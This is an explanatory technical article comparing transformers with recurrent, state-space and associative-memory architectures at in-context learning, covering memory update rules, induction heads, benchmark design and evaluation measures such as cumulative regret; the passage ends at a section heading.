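# Can non-transformer architectures match transformers at in-context learning, and what makes the comparison fair?

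## What is in-context learning, and which architectures compete with the transformer?

A language model is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Training sets the model's weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards. In-context learning is improvement at a task that comes from examples or other information in the prompt, with no change to those weights. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, give a short example:

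> maison → house, chat → cat, chien →

A capable model continues with "dog", although nothing in the prompt names the task. Each worked input-output pair is called a demonstration. The prompt above has two, so it is a two-shot prompt. In some tests with many classes, "shot" instead means one demonstration per class.

Most research on in-context learning has used transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer stores a record of every token it has processed and retrieves information from it through an operation called attention. As the text gets longer, the record grows and retrieval takes more computation. Competing architectures either compress the past into a memory of fixed size or keep the whole record and retrieve information from it differently. Whether they match transformers at learning from a prompt depends partly on what is measured.

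### One name, three measurements

The term "in-context learning" spread with GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model no demonstrations, one, or as many as its 2,048-token window would hold, typically 10 to 100. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, it scored 64.3% with none, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The demonstrations added only about seven points because most of the score came from facts already in the weights. Even those seven points may not reflect learning in a strong sense, since a model that met many quizzes in training may use the demonstrations only to recognise which familiar task it faces. Brown and colleagues defined their terms to leave that question open.

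To rule recognition out, other researchers train small models from scratch on nothing but learning problems. Garg and colleagues drew a random linear function of 20 input variables, fed a transformer a run of points and their values, and trained it to predict the value at each next point. Every prompt used a new function. On their definition, a model $M$ in-context learns a class of functions up to error $\varepsilon$ if

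$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell\big(M(P), f(x_{\text{query}})\big)\big] \le \varepsilon, \qquad P = (x_1, f(x_1), \dots, x_k, f(x_k), x_{\text{query}}),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error of a prediction and the average runs over random functions and inputs. Their transformer, with 9.5 million parameters, reached a normalised squared error of 0.02 after 20 examples, the point at which least squares (the optimal method here) becomes exact. After 40 examples the error was 0.0006. Memorised functions cannot explain this, since the best of the 32 million it had met in training would have left an error of about 0.2.

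Training models from scratch on small problems also lets researchers keep size, training time and data the same across architectures. Published language models differ in all three, as Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) point out in *Is Attention Required for ICL?* But the small models are not trained on text, so their success shows only that an architecture can acquire a learning procedure when its whole training consists of learning problems. It does not show whether ordinary pretraining on text would instil the same procedure. This line of work predates transformers. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) traces it back to a 2001 experiment in which Hochreiter and colleagues trained an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, to do regression from examples in its input.

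The loosest definition of in-context learning doesn't involve tasks. Some researchers use the term for the whole improvement in prediction from early to late tokens in a document, which occurs because later tokens have more text before them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measures it as the prediction loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, so a more negative score means more improvement. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had already found a gap between transformers and recurrent networks on this kind of measure. It compared LSTMs and transformers trained on the same text with the same context length. At equal parameter counts, the LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as the transformers did, but were worse on later ones.

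Recurrent designs have improved much since then. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained recurrent models of up to 8 billion parameters that matched or beat transformers on standard benchmarks. However, these recurrent models could not reliably retrieve a fact from a context of only 500 tokens.

Models that do well on one of the three measurements tend to do well on the others, but not always. A model can lower its loss by picking up a document's subject and vocabulary and still fail to infer a rule from four demonstrations. A claim that one architecture beats another at in-context learning therefore needs to specify the measurement.

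### How each architecture carries earlier tokens forward

In a transformer's attention layer, each token's input vector $x_t$ yields three further vectors through learned weight matrices: a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The layer appends the key and the value to its key-value cache, the stored record of every earlier token. Leaving out a scaling constant, its output is

$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp(q_t^\top k_j)}\, v_i .$$

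The attention layer compares the query with every stored key, uses the softmax function to turn the similarities into positive weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. Because the softmax is exponential, a key that matches only slightly better than the others can receive nearly all the weight.

A recurrent network has no cache. It carries a recurrent state of fixed size and rewrites it at every token. The simplest version computes $s_t = \sigma(W_R s_{t-1} + W_I x_t)$, with $\sigma$ a squashing function, and it trains badly, because the training signal fades as it passes back through many steps. The LSTM (long short-term memory) adds gates:

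$$c_t = r_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t .$$

Here $c_t$ is the memory, $z_t$ is the new content and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. Each entry of the gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old content is kept, from none at zero to all at one, and $i_t$ controls how much new content enters. An LSTM computes its gates from the previous state as well as the input, so training must process the text one token at a time.

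State-space models remove that bottleneck by making the update linear in the state: $s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t$. In S4, an early example, the matrices are the same at every token. In Mamba they depend on the current input, so the model can keep some tokens and discard others. Irie and Gershman describe Mamba's core as an LSTM memory whose gates no longer depend on the previous state. This lets hardware process all positions of a training text in parallel, but a linear network cannot perform some computations that a fully recurrent one can.

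Linear attention starts from the transformer and arrives at nearly the same place. Without the softmax, the sum in the attention formula regroups:

$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i\,(k_i^\top q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^\top\Big) q_t = S_t q_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top .$$

The layer now needs only the matrix $S_t$, not the individual keys and values. The size of $S_t$ stays the same however many pairs have gone into it. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, derived this recurrent form for a version that also passes keys and queries through a fixed function and divides the output by a running normaliser.

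Adding pair after pair to one matrix has an obvious weakness, which is that nothing ever leaves. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, replaced the plain sum with the delta rule, an error-correcting update from 1960:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top .$$

The product $S_{t-1}k_t$ is what the memory already returns for the new key. The layer subtracts it from the new value and writes only the difference, scaled by $\beta_t$, which it computes from the input. This update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac12\lVert v_t - S k_t\rVert^2$, performed as the model processes the input.

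Most recent fixed-memory designs combine either this update or the plain sum with some form of decay, so they are closely related despite their different names. The table below follows the comparison by Irie and Gershman. In it, $\lambda_t$ is a single decay factor between zero and one, and $a_t$ is a vector of such factors.

| Model | Update of the matrix state |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | $S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ |
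| Mamba-2 | $S_t = \lambda_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ |
| Gated linear attention | $S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(a_t) + v_t k_t^\top$ |
| DeltaNet | $S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t (v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)k_t^\top$ |
| Gated DeltaNet | $S_t = \lambda_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t (v_t - \lambda_t S_{t-1}k_t)k_t^\top$ |

Mamba-2 is called a state-space model and gated linear attention an attention variant, but they differ here only in whether the decay is one number or several.

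Associative-memory networks such as Memory Mosaics take a different route. They store every key-value pair, as a transformer does, and treat retrieval as a statistical estimate of the value that goes with a given key. Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *Memory Mosaics at scale*, use Gaussian kernel regression, a weighted average in which nearby keys count most:

$$f(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(-\beta \lVert k-k_i\rVert^2)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(-\beta \lVert k-k_j\rVert^2)}\, v_i .$$

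The parameter $\beta$ sets how quickly a stored pair's influence falls off with distance. If all the keys have the same length, the squared distance is $-2k^\top k_i$ plus a term that is the same for every pair. This term cancels, leaving softmax attention. The networks still differ from transformers in some details, since they use the same formula for keys and queries and have no explicit encoding of position.

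### Three pairs in a cache and in a matrix

A small calculation shows what a fixed memory gives up. Take three pairs whose keys have two dimensions and whose values are plain numbers:

$$k_1=(1,0),\ v_1=10; \qquad k_2=(0,1),\ v_2=20; \qquad k_3=(0.6,0.8),\ v_3=30.$$

Softmax attention keeps all nine numbers. If a later query equals $k_1$, its dot products with the three keys are 1, 0 and 0.6. A trained layer can scale up its queries, which enlarges these differences. If this multiplies the dot products by 20 before the softmax, the first pair gets more than 99.9% of the weight and the layer returns 10.0. Kernel regression with $\beta = 10$ gives exactly the same answer because these keys all have length one.

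Linear attention keeps a state of two numbers. After two pairs the state is $(10, 20)$, and it returns both values exactly because the first two keys are orthogonal (their dot product is zero). The third pair adds $30 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (18, 24)$, making the state $(28, 44)$. The query $k_1$ now returns 28, which is the correct value of 10 plus 18 from the third pair.

The delta rule does better with the same two numbers. Before writing the third pair, it reads $10 \times 0.6 + 20 \times 0.8 = 22$, computes an error of 8, and adds $8 \times (0.6, 0.8)$, which changes the state to $(14.8, 26.4)$.

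| Query | Correct value | Softmax attention | Linear attention | Delta rule, $\beta_t = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 10 | 10.0 | 28 | 14.8 |
| $k_2$ | 20 | 20.2 | 44 | 26.4 |
| $k_3$ | 30 | 29.8 | 52 | 30 |

The newest pair is retrieved exactly, and the older two are distorted, though less than before. Dividing by a normaliser would not fix linear attention, which would then return 17.5, 24.4 and 21.7.

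No update rule could fix this example, because a state that returns 10 for $k_1$ and 20 for $k_2$ must be $(10, 20)$, which returns 22 for $k_3$. Schlag and colleagues state the general limit. Keys of dimension $d$ have at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, so the stored values start to interfere beyond $d$ pairs. With three-dimensional keys, the state could have stored all three pairs without interference.

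The transformer's advantage depends on the softmax as well as the cache. A layer that kept all nine numbers but dropped the softmax would also return 28, 44 and 52, since it computes the same sum in a different order. Irie and Gershman emphasize the softmax for this reason, arguing that without its sharp selection, even an endlessly growing cache is no more powerful than a fixed matrix.

Fixed memories can have an advantage when facts change. Suppose a model stores only the first two pairs, and then $k_1$ gets a new value of 50. When queried with $k_1$, plain linear attention returns 60, the sum of the old and new values. Softmax attention gives both copies of the key equal weight and returns the average of their values, 30, unless positional information distinguishes them. The delta rule replaces the old value and returns 50.

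### Induction heads

Researchers have traced much of in-context learning in transformers to a mechanism called the induction head. Suppose a text contains the name "Marta Ruiz" and, a page later, "Marta" again. Two attention heads (units that each run attention separately within a layer) produce "Ruiz" as follows.

1. In an earlier layer, a head at each position attends to the token just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at "Ruiz" now also carries the information that "Marta" came before.
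2. When the model reaches the second "Marta", a head in a later layer forms a query that matches positions preceded by "Marta". The best match is the position of "Ruiz".
3. That head, the induction head proper, copies what it finds there and so raises the probability that the next token is "Ruiz".

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in training, so Olsson and colleagues identify these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The heads occur in attention-only models with two layers but not in those with one. In a single layer, the key at "Ruiz" contains no information about "Marta", because no earlier layer has put it there.

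It is not settled whether this simple copying explains in-context learning in general. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers throughout training and found that induction heads form abruptly, in the same early phase in which the gap between early-token and late-token loss opens up. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced that gap, but they acknowledged that their evidence for large models was correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of silencing every induction head in pretrained language models that were predicting synthetic token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters dropped to chance. A model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance, so something else contributed there. Silencing an equal number of other heads had little effect. Because the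 sequences were artificial, extending these results to translation or classification remains an inference.

Training conditions also affect when the mechanism appears. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a longer context delays it, so two models stopped at the same point in training may differ only because they were trained with different context lengths.

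To compare other architectures with the transformer, it helps to view an induction head as performing two steps. The first joins neighbouring tokens into a pair ("Marta" as key, "Ruiz" as value), and the second retrieves the value by its key. An architecture that joins tokens some other way doesn't need a second layer. A short convolution, which is a learned weighted sum over the current token and a few before it, is enough. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, tested one-layer models on associative recall, in which the model must return the value for a queried key. Plain attention scored 2%, and attention with a short convolution scored 99%. A one-layer Mamba also scored 99%, and it still scored 98% with its convolution removed, so its recurrence must have joined the tokens. The absence of induction heads in a recurrent model is therefore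 weak evidence that it can't complete a repeated pattern.

### Why a fixed state is worth having

A transformer compares each new token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, so the thousandth token requires a thousand comparisons. The cache grows with the length of the text, and the total work grows with the square of that length. A recurrent model performs the same update on the same amount of memory at every token. Katharopoulos and colleagues reported that one such model, the linear transformer, generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster than a standard transformer of the time, with similar quality. The quality claim has held up less well. Irie and Gershman judge that the original linear transformer lags well behind softmax attention in practice, and much of the later work on decay and the delta rule tries to close that gap.

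A fixed-size state is attractive for in-context learning because it might let a model use very many demonstrations. Lee and colleagues imagine running a model over a whole dataset once, saving the resulting state, and starting from it for each new query, as a substitute for fine-tuning (further training of the weights on a task). A transformer's cache can serve the same purpose, but it grows with every demonstration. Memory Mosaics also keep all the key-value pairs, so the case for them depends on whether they learn more from the same stored information.

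Developers have already adopted recurrent architectures for their efficiency, but cautiously, in hybrid models that keep some full attention alongside the recurrent part. Qwen3-Next, for example, builds on Gated DeltaNet, and Falcon-H1 builds on Mamba-2.

### What an architecture can represent and what training finds

An architecture can fail at a task because no setting of its weights solves it, or because good settings exist but training does not reach them. A benchmark score looks the same in both cases, and much of the disagreement about recurrent models is about which of the two a low score reflects.

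Linear attention gives a clean example of representation. Suppose each demonstration is an input $z_i$ with a target $f(z_i)$, and the layer's weights happen to make $z_i$ the key and $f(z_i)$ the value. After $n$ demonstrations the state is

$$S_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f(z_i)\, z_i^\top ,$$

which is exactly the weight matrix that one step of gradient descent, starting from zero with a learning rate of 1, would produce for linear regression. Irie and Gershman set out the general version of this construction, due to von Oswald and colleagues. So a single layer can, with suitable weights, learn from its prompt in a perfectly literal sense. It does not learn very well. Up to a scaling factor this is the same estimate that Garg and colleagues used as a simple baseline, and their trained transformer beat it by a wide margin. The construction also sets the weights by hand, and so leaves open whether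 training would arrive at anything like them.

A model can fail at a task it is able to solve because training doesn't find the solution. In the recall experiments by Okpekpe and Orvieto, two-layer transformers succeeded across a wide range of learning rates (the size of each training step). Mamba's accuracy was near zero at most learning rates and nearly perfect in a narrow band, so someone who tried only a few rates could have wrongly concluded that Mamba is incapable of the task. One-layer attention failed in a different way, since making it wider did not help. This fits theoretical work showing that one layer is too few for the induction task.

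Allen-Zhu sums up one side of this as "existence is cheap; learnability is everything". That seems right for elaborate mechanisms that training may never exploit. It is too optimistic for memory, because sometimes no solution exists. No training run will recover 10, 20 and 30 from the two-number state above. A failed training run is much weaker evidence of a limit than an arithmetic proof like this one, at least until somebody has searched the learning rates.

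## Which tasks measure in-context learning?

The meaning of a low score depends on what the test requires. In some tasks a model has to combine all the demonstrations into one estimate, and in others it has to find and reproduce a single item from the prompt. In natural-language tests it may hardly need the demonstrations, because it learned the answers in pretraining. The table gives a small example of each main type.

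| Task | Sample prompt | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | (1, 0) → 2; (0, 1) → −1; (3, 1) → | 5 |
| Classification | (0.9, 1.1) → b; (−1.0, 0.2) → a; (−0.7, −0.1) → a; (1.2, 0.8) → | b |
| Associative recall | k 7 m 2 t 5 m | 2 |
| Multi-query recall | k 7 m 2 t 5 r 9, then t ? k ? r ? | 5, 7, 9 |
| Copying | d q q m x, then a delimiter | d q q m x |
| N-gram retrieval | r t k b x m d, then the query t k | b x m |
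| Random automaton | abacab, acac, aba | b or c, equally likely |
| Few-shot classification | "My card never came" → card arrival; "What do you charge abroad?" → foreign fees; "Where is my new card?" → | card arrival |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Several solved questions, then "Which gas do plants absorb? A. Helium B. Carbon dioxide C. Neon D. Argon" | B |

### Functions drawn afresh for every prompt

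In Garg and colleagues' regression task, no single demonstration contains the answer, so the model has to combine several. Lee and colleagues add a classification task built the same way. For each prompt, they draw new cluster centres at random in 16 dimensions, scatter points around them, and give each cluster an arbitrary label. The label "b" may mark different regions in different prompts, so the weights can store a method for classifying points but not the answers.

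The number of training functions can be finite. When Garg and colleagues trained on only 10,000 distinct linear functions, their transformer did about as well on new ones, although the best memorised function would have left a normalised error of about 0.5.

The weights can still store what the functions have in common. In one variant, only 3 of the 20 input variables matter. A model that has learned this in training needs fewer examples than least squares, which doesn't assume it. The transformer beat least squares on this variant. These tasks therefore test both learning from the prompt and knowledge from training about the kind of problem.

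Lee and colleagues also use an image-labelling task. In some training prompts, the class of the query image appears three times among the labelled examples. A second class also appears three times, so the model can't just name the most common label. It can use the examples of the query's class, or it can memorise during training which label goes with which image. The task measures how readily an architecture uses the prompt when it could memorise instead.

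### Recall, copying and retrieval

Associative recall requires exact lookup. The older version has a vocabulary of about 50 tokens and a single query at the end of the prompt. Okpekpe and Orvieto point out that any token can be a key in one prompt and a value in the next, so a model cannot rely on a token always having the same role.

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, found this version too easy. Gated-convolution models, which mix tokens through long learned filters and element-by-element multiplication, solved it for most sequence lengths but still predicted real text worse than transformers did. They proposed a multi-query version with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and several queries, at varying distances from the pairs they refer to. A model with more dimensions than tokens can give every token its own orthogonal direction, which prevents the interference shown in the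 three-pair example above, but a small model can't do this with 8,192 tokens. The varying distances prevent a model from succeeding with a filter that always looks back the same number of steps.

Copying requires the model to reproduce a whole string in order, while n-gram retrieval gives it a short query and requires only the tokens that followed that query in the text. *Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2026) tests n-gram retrieval with the query placed either after the text or before it. If the query comes last, a recurrent model has to retain the whole text, since any part might be needed. If it comes first, the model can discard whatever doesn't match. The answer is the same either way, so a difference between the two scores points to memory capacity. In another task, position retrieval, the model sees one token from the text and outputs a special token for its position.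 The model can't copy this answer because it never appears in the text.

Small design choices can let a model find the matching item without comparing it with the query. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) describes two such shortcuts. If only a small fixed set of tokens can ever be the match, a model can memorise that set. If the matching item has an unusual average value, a model can spot it from that alone. The paper's own benchmark prevents both by using random vectors that all follow the same distribution. The query correlates with just one earlier vector, so a model can identify the match only by comparing vectors with the query. It then has to predict a transformed copy of the vector that follows the match.

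### Languages from random automata

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RegBench, which requires a model to infer a whole probability distribution. RegBench generates its text with finite automata. A finite automaton is a set of states connected by arrows, each labelled with a symbol, and following arrows at random produces a string. The automaton in the table has two states. The first always emits "a" and leads to the second, which emits "b" or "c" and leads back to the first.

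RegBench's automata are larger, with 4 to 12 states, up to 18 symbols and up to four possible continuations from each state. A prompt contains 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, about 380 symbols in total, and every test automaton is new. The prompt doesn't show the states, and the same symbol can lead to different continuations depending on what came before it, so the model has to gather statistics from all the strings.

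Akyürek and colleagues use two scores. Accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the automaton could have produced that symbol. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities. In the table's example, a model that gives "b" a probability of 90% and "c" 10% has perfect accuracy, but its distance from the true distribution is 0.4.

### How much of a few-shot score is stored knowledge?

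MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from law to physics. The solved questions in the prompt show the format but rarely contain the fact needed to answer the next question. A high score can therefore come almost entirely from knowledge learned in pretraining.

One way to check whether a task measures in-context learning is to subtract the score without demonstrations from the score with them. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reports both scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On SST-2, where the model judges whether a film review is positive, accuracy rose from 90.4% with no demonstrations to 92.5% with eight. On QQP, where it judges whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy rose from 40.6% to 78.4%.

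Most of the QQP gain probably came from something other than learning the task. When Krishna Kumar reversed the label of every demonstration, accuracy still rose to 71.6%, even though reversed labels can't teach the correct rule. The starting score was below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the demonstrations may mainly have corrected a bias towards one of the two answers.

Zhang and Bottou tested which benchmarks rely on stored knowledge by removing part of a model's memory. Their Memory Mosaics v2 has a short-term memory for the latest 256 tokens and a long-term memory for older ones. They deleted the long-term memory after training and reran 19 benchmarks. The average score on 13 of them barely changed, from 56.8% to 56.6%. These 13 included ARC (science questions), PIQA and HellaSwag (common sense), GSM8K (arithmetic), and a variant of MMLU, on which the score fell from 48.2%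 to 46.8%.

The experiment shows that text more than 256 tokens back contributed almost nothing on the 13 benchmarks, which makes them poor tests of learning from many demonstrations. The conclusion that they test stored knowledge almost exclusively goes a little too far, because the last 256 tokens were still available. BoolQ, one of the 13, asks yes-or-no questions that normally come with a passage containing the answer, and most of those passages are short enough to fit in that span.

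Okpekpe and Orvieto, by contrast, cite MMLU as an example of a task that needs strong copying or in-context learning. Both views may be partly right, since answering with a letter requires a small lookup within the question to match an option to its label.

Scores on the other six benchmarks fell without long-term memory, but this doesn't prove that those benchmarks measure learning from examples either. One is the reading test RACE, whose passages often exceed 256 tokens, so the model may have scored lower just because it lost part of the passage.

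### Labels with and without meaning

Classification tests come closer to measuring learning from the prompt, provided that the labels don't give the answer away. Zhang and Bottou use three:

| Test | Input | Classes | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | A bank customer's query | 77 intents | 24 |
| TacRED | A sentence that mentions two things | 41 relations between them | 77 |
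| GoEmotions | A Reddit comment | 28 emotions | 26 |

Each test has a semantic and an anonymous version. In the semantic version, the labels are ordinary words such as "happy" and "angry". A model that learned these words in pretraining can match a comment to a label by meaning, and needs the demonstrations mainly to identify the available labels. The anonymous version replaces the words with labels such as "class 1" and "class 2". Nothing in pretraining connects an irritated comment with "class 2", so the model has to learn the connection from the prompt.

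In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) replaced the labels "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar". Across seven tasks, small models lost much more accuracy from the change than large ones, which suggests that the small models had relied more on what the labels meant.

Wei and colleagues also reversed the labels, so that the demonstrations contradicted pretraining. They scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that fully followed the demonstrations would score close to zero. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models barely changed. In Krishna Kumar's later test with eight reversed demonstrations, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell to 47.4% on SST-2, which is about chance, so the demonstrations disrupted the original labeling rule but did not replace it.

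Fine-tuning, like model size, affects how well a model follows reversed labels. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions) made models worse at it. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training on arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability. Two architectures could therefore score differently on such a test just because their developers fine-tuned them differently.

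Anonymous labels reduce the help from pretraining but don't eliminate it. A model that can already distinguish anger from joy only has to learn which one is "class 2". If the classes are clusters of random points, it also has to learn the categories themselves.

### From a single score to cumulative regret

The simplest measure is accuracy with a fixed number of examples in the prompt, but two models that score the same with 16 examples may score very differently with 4. Lee and colleagues therefore plot accuracy or error against the number of examples. The curve shows how many examples a model needs to reach a given score and whether it keeps improving with more. They extend the curve well past 31 examples, the most in any prompt during training.

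A curve is easier to judge next to the best achievable result. For regression without noise, that is least squares. With noise it is ridge regression, which shrinks the estimated weights towards zero:

$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

The rows of $X$ are the example inputs, $y$ holds their values and $\lambda$ sets the amount of shrinkage. If the true weights and the noise are Gaussian, the right $\lambda$ gives the lowest possible average squared error. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a transformer can come close to this optimum by approximating ridge regression as it reads the prompt.

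Several architectures beat the logistic regression that Lee and colleagues used as a baseline for classification, so a standard method doesn't always show the best possible performance. Logistic regression is fitted to a single prompt, whereas the models were trained on many and could learn how the clusters are typically spread.

The general ideal is the Bayes predictor. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, write it as

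$$\xi(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\, d\tau .$$

The Bayes-optimal predictor makes a prediction for every possible task $\tau$ and averages them, weighting each task by its probability given the prompt so far. For a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, it predicts heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ flips. No model can have a lower average log loss over the same mix of tasks. However, nobody knows an efficient general way to compute this predictor for RegBench, so Akyürek and colleagues compare models against simpler methods, such as counting which symbols followed the same short sequence earlier in the prompt.

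Cumulative regret adds up a model's shortfall over the whole sequence. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, define it as

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\log \mu(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the model and $\mu$ is the true source of the data. Suppose a coin always lands heads. The true source gives heads a probability of 1 every time and has no loss. The Bayes predictor gives it $\tfrac12, \tfrac23, \tfrac34$ and $\tfrac45$ on the first four flips, for a total regret of $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. A slower learner that stays at $\tfrac12$ for the second flip and then catches up has a regret of 2.74 bits. A test on the fourth flip alone would score the two as equal.

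Even the ideal predictor has some regret here, because it has to learn information that the true source already contains. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore also plot the regret of a Bayes-optimal algorithm on the one family of sequences where they can compute it. Other papers measure regret against a different reference. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026), for example, uses the best single expert in a panel. A model that combines the experts well can beat the best one, which makes its regret negative, and one model's regret was −21.1. Regret figures are therefore not comparable between papers that use different references.

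The summed prediction loss is enough to rank models on the same sequences, because the reference shifts every total by the same amount. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) describes this sum as the area under the learning curve, which is smaller for a model that adapts faster.

### Do small tasks predict behaviour on text?

Arora and colleagues measured how much recall contributes to transformers' advantage on real text. They trained transformers and gated-convolution models on the same 10 billion tokens, then singled out tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the same document but rarely in training, such as "Ruiz" when "Marta Ruiz" appears a second time. These were 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for 82% of the gap between the two kinds of model on average. Among the smaller models, their share of the gap ranged from 40% for a plain convolution to 100% for two of the more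 advanced designs.

Recall was thus the right ability to test, but the old task was too easy to show the difference. The multi-query version shows it, but Arora and colleagues designed it after seeing the gap, so its agreement with the gap is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

One finding from RegBench, which uses artificial strings, has carried over to real language. Akyürek and colleagues found that transformers trained on RegBench develop n-gram heads, which work like induction heads but match several preceding symbols instead of one. When they built such heads into language models with 340 million parameters before training them on ordinary text, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by up to 6.7%. This doesn't establish that RegBench scores would rank language models correctly.

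A small task also becomes less informative once developers design models to do well on it. Gonon and colleagues note that developers built Hyena, a gated-convolution model, and some state-space models specifically to close the gap with attention on recall tests. A good score on the older tests is therefore weak evidence of how well those models will handle text.

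## Can recurrent and state-space models learn a task from examples at all?

Recurrent and state-space models can learn a task from examples, at least on small problems, although two early comparisons of recurrent networks with transformers seemed to conflict with each other. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) found in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that an LSTM learned from examples in its prompt better than transformers did. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) could not get a recurrent network to learn this way at all in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*.

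### Two early results

Xie and colleagues trained their networks on artificial text from hidden Markov models, which move at random between unseen states and emit a token that depends on the current state. Each of the 1,000 training documents came from one of five such models, called concepts, which differed in how likely each move was. Unlike any training document, a test prompt strung together up to 64 short examples from one concept, separated by a delimiter, and the network had to complete one more.

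A network can still succeed by working out which concept produced the examples. If $\theta^*$ is the true concept, Bayes' rule gives each concept $\theta$ a weight of

$$p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}) \propto p(\theta)\,\exp\big(n\,r_n(\theta)\big), \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)}$$

after $n$ examples. For the true concept the exponential is always 1. For a rival that fits the examples worse, $r_n$ is negative and the weight shrinks with every example. If each example is twice as likely under the true concept, ten examples favour it by about 1,000 to 1. Xie and colleagues proved that this leads to optimal predictions as long as the evidence in each example outweighs the disturbance from the unnatural joins between examples.

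The table shows the networks' accuracy with 64 examples of ten tokens each, for three vocabulary sizes.

| Model | Parameters | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

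Xie and colleagues suggest that the LSTM did well because it resembles a hidden Markov model. Such a model is usually tracked by keeping a probability for each hidden state and updating it at every token, which is a recurrent computation with a fixed-size memory. The task also only requires a network to recognise one of five concepts seen in training. When Xie and colleagues gave a four-layer transformer prompts from five new concepts, it failed to learn them.

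Chan and colleagues designed the image-labelling task described earlier, which a network can solve either from the prompt or from memorised labels. They trained on 1,600 classes of handwritten characters, and in 90% of the training sequences the query's class appeared three times among the eight labelled images. The test used four examples from each of two new classes, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned to the classes at random, so guessing would score 50%. Transformers learned to use the examples. LSTMs and simple recurrent networks never scored above chance in 15 runs of each architecture at each of two depths.

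The networks had the same depth and width, but the 12-layer LSTM had about 628,000 parameters and the 12-layer transformer 831,000. Having a quarter fewer parameters seems unlikely to explain a complete failure. The transformers also memorised as well as the recurrent networks or slightly better, so better memorisation doesn't explain the failure either.

The two results are compatible because the training data rewarded different things. Identifying the concept behind one of Xie and colleagues' documents helps a network predict the rest of the document, so training encourages that skill directly. In the image task, a network can get a perfect training score by memorising every label, without using the prompt. Chan and colleagues showed that recurrent networks didn't pick up in-context learning under those conditions, which leaves open whether they could learn it when the task can't be solved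 any other way.

### Thirteen architectures on the same tasks

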